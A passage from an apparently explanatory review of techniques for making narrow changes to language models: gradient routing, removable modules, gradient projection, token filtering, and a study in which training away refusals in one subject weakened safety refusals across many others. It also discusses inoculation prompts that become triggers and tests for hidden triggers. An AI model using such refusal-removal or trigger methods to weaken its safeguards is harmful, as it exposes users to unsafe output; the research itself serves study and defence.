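A made-up word doesn't solve the problem either. O'Brien and colleagues varied the wording around their quarantine token in training, but the token still acted as a trigger. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and finds far fewer accidental triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead adds a second round of training that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

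### Sending gradients to chosen weights

Prompts and penalties leave the model free to store a new behavior anywhere. Gradient routing lets the developer decide where. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask inside the network:

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × stopped activation

The stopped activation has the same value but passes no gradient back, so the mask determines which parts of the network learn from a given example or token without changing what the model computes.

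In their clearest experiment, they routed a single word, "California". While training a 303-million-parameter model from scratch, they changed the backward pass wherever that word was the next token, so that in 13 of the 20 layers gradient could pass through only the first number of the hidden state. After training, they compared that number's direction with the output vector of every token. "California" was the closest match, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento were also near the top, although they had not routed those words. Raising that number made the model write about California.

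Once part of a network specializes in a subject, the network also uses that part for related text, which trains it further even when the text is unlabeled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It helps when the goal is to remove a whole subject, because it makes up for missing labels. But it also shows that applying a rule to one token can affect how the network learns a much broader concept.

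#### Removable parts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed this into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserve a small part of the weights in every layer for the subject to be removed. Examples labeled with that subject update only the reserved weights, and some of the other examples run with those weights switched off. After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes the subject.

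They tested the method by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more knowledge of biology than leaving out the biology articles did. It needed about 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. The model took 350 fine-tuning steps to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model that had lost this knowledge through RMU, a method applied after training, took only 50.

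To test the method with missing labels, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, though its training data had included 144 million unlabeled ones. Less than 1 percent of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The models were small and all these results measure prediction loss, so the results don't show whether the method would remove a dangerous skill from a large model.

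In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject, and developers can switch these modules on or off for different users. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They could remove each subject about as thoroughly as if the model had never trained on it. The method needed one training run instead of five, and its results stayed close to those of data filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

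In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues used GRAM to remove one story topic. The model's loss on that topic then matched that of an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. For a model trained without the topic, the figure was 65 percent. Much of the ability can remain because most of what a model needs to predict such stories also occurs in stories about other things. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

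Most of these methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead applies routing to an existing mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many MLPs. The method freezes the attention layers and other shared weights, and trains only a set of removable experts on hazardous text. It trains the original experts on general text with the removable ones switched off, so that the original experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already hold.

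#### Removing shared directions from the gradient

A developer can also choose the direction of an update. Under the first-order rule, a training step doesn't change a prediction if the step is perpendicular to that prediction's gradient. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses this to remove a skill while protecting others:

1. Compute gradients on 16 small batches of text that represent the skills to keep.
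2. Find the main directions of these gradients.
3. Subtract the part of the removal gradient that lies along those directions.
4. Apply a mask, so that only selected weights change.

The fourth step can undo some of the third. Suppose the model has two weights, the gradient of a skill to keep is (1, 1), and the removal gradient is (3, 1). Subtracting the shared part, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1), whose inner product with (1, 1) is zero. If the mask then allows only the first weight to change, the update becomes (1, 0), and the inner product rises to 1. Masking both sets of gradients before removing the shared part would avoid this. Even then, the protection would be exact only for small steps of plain gradient descent and for skills that the 16 batches represent well.

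### Filtering tokens during pretraining

Keeping a skill out of a model is easier if the model hasn't learned it yet. Rathi and Radford worked in this setting when they compared masking the loss on medical tokens with replacing those tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using a small classifier to find the medical tokens. The goal was to keep medical knowledge out of the models while preserving everything else, including the closely related field of biology.

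When token filtering and document filtering did the same damage to a model's medical predictions, token filtering harmed its biology predictions less. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both kinds of filter, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. A document about a football club may have one paragraph on a player's knee surgery. A document filter has to keep that paragraph or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove only the medical words.

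For each filtered model, they estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. When the medical tokens were replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. When documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

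Measuring loss on medical text favors loss masking, which acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models with questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. Models trained with token filtering correctly answered consumers' health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. They also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, so a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn to refuse questions about it.

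This is the strongest evidence that choosing tokens can keep a change narrow, but the filter prevents the model from learning medicine, so there is no existing knowledge to disturb. Fine-tuning on the supervised tokens, however, has to alter weights that the model already uses for other things.

### A targeted removal that spread

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to remove one kind of refusal from models that had already had safety training. A company might want this for a security assistant that has to discuss attacks. They collected a model's own refusals in one subject and trained the model to make them less probable, using a method called negative preference optimization:

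loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p_new / p_old))

Here p_new is the probability of the refusal under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the original model, σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the push fades as the refusal becomes less likely. The training data contain no harmful answers. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Mistral refused test prompts in six subjects.

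| Subject of the prompts | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medicine and law | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
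| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

When Mushtaq and colleagues removed a model's refusals about cybersecurity, the change affected mainly one other subject. Removing its refusals about safety affected almost every other subject, and cybersecurity refusals fell by 57 percentage points, about as much as safety refusals did. The model's general-knowledge score on MMLU fell only from 59.1 to 58.0. The researchers had stopped training early to protect that score, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the edit was local.

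The first-order rule may explain why the change spread. Refusals in different subjects often start with the same words, and Lu and colleagues found that the gradient of an answer's first token is similar for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that sound alarming. Lowering the probability of "Sorry" after one kind of prompt would therefore lower it after others. Mushtaq and colleagues measured the overlap between subjects in an early layer of the original model. Safety overlapped with all the other subjects, and cybersecurity mostly with safety, which matches the pattern of damage. This is weak evidence that overlap can predict the spread, because there were only two removals to compare.

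The last column shows the results after adding ordinary training on refusals from the other subjects. Refusals recovered completely for cybersecurity but only partly for bias. Adding such examples protects the subjects a developer thinks to include, but it may not protect the rest.

### A procedure for a narrow change

No method here guarantees a narrow change, but the experiments support a sensible order of work:

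1. **Write the tests before training.** Collect examples of the target behavior, rewordings of them and similar inputs on which the model should not change. Keep all of these out of the training data.
2. **Supervise everything the model has to write.** For a new fact, mask the prompt and score the whole answer, including the end-of-text token. If the data also contain an unwanted habit, mask the sentences that express it.
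3. **Be careful with masks based on scores.** Selective token masking and the mask in *TAME* may also remove the tokens that carry the lesson, so check that the model still learns the target behavior.
4. **Start with gentle training.** Use a low learning rate, and train on all the changes together in mixed batches. For facts, try a single MLP matrix in a later layer first.
5. **Add data where damage is likely.** Include ordinary examples from neighboring subjects, and some in the same format as the training data, so that the format doesn't become a trigger. If a KL penalty blocks the new behavior, apply it to unrelated prompts, where it doesn't oppose the training answers.
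6. **Use routing or filtering when training from scratch.** Both can keep a whole subject removable or absent, which fine-tuning rarely achieves.

The tests should then cover more than the target and a general benchmark.

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Target prompts, with the model writing the whole answer | The model hasn't learned the change |
| Rewordings, and irrelevant text before the prompt | The change depends on one wording |
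| Related facts, or harmless prompts that resemble the target | The change has spread to similar inputs |
| Refusals and harmful answers in other subjects | The change has spread in ways that knowledge tests miss |
| General questions in the format or vocabulary of the training data, with the training prompt, and with its opposite | The change is hidden behind a trigger |
| Token-by-token predictions on ordinary text | An average conceals a few large shifts |
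| Brief retraining on removed material | The model has only suppressed the skill |

The comparison should include the original model and an ordinary fine-tuning run stopped at the same score on the target, since a model that has learned less will usually have fewer side effects. It should also cover several random seeds. With one of Dubiński and colleagues' system prompts, some inoculated models never showed the Hitler persona and others showed it 90 percent of the time. Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If a model gives harmful answers 3 percent of the time, there is about a 5 percent chance that 100 answers will include none.
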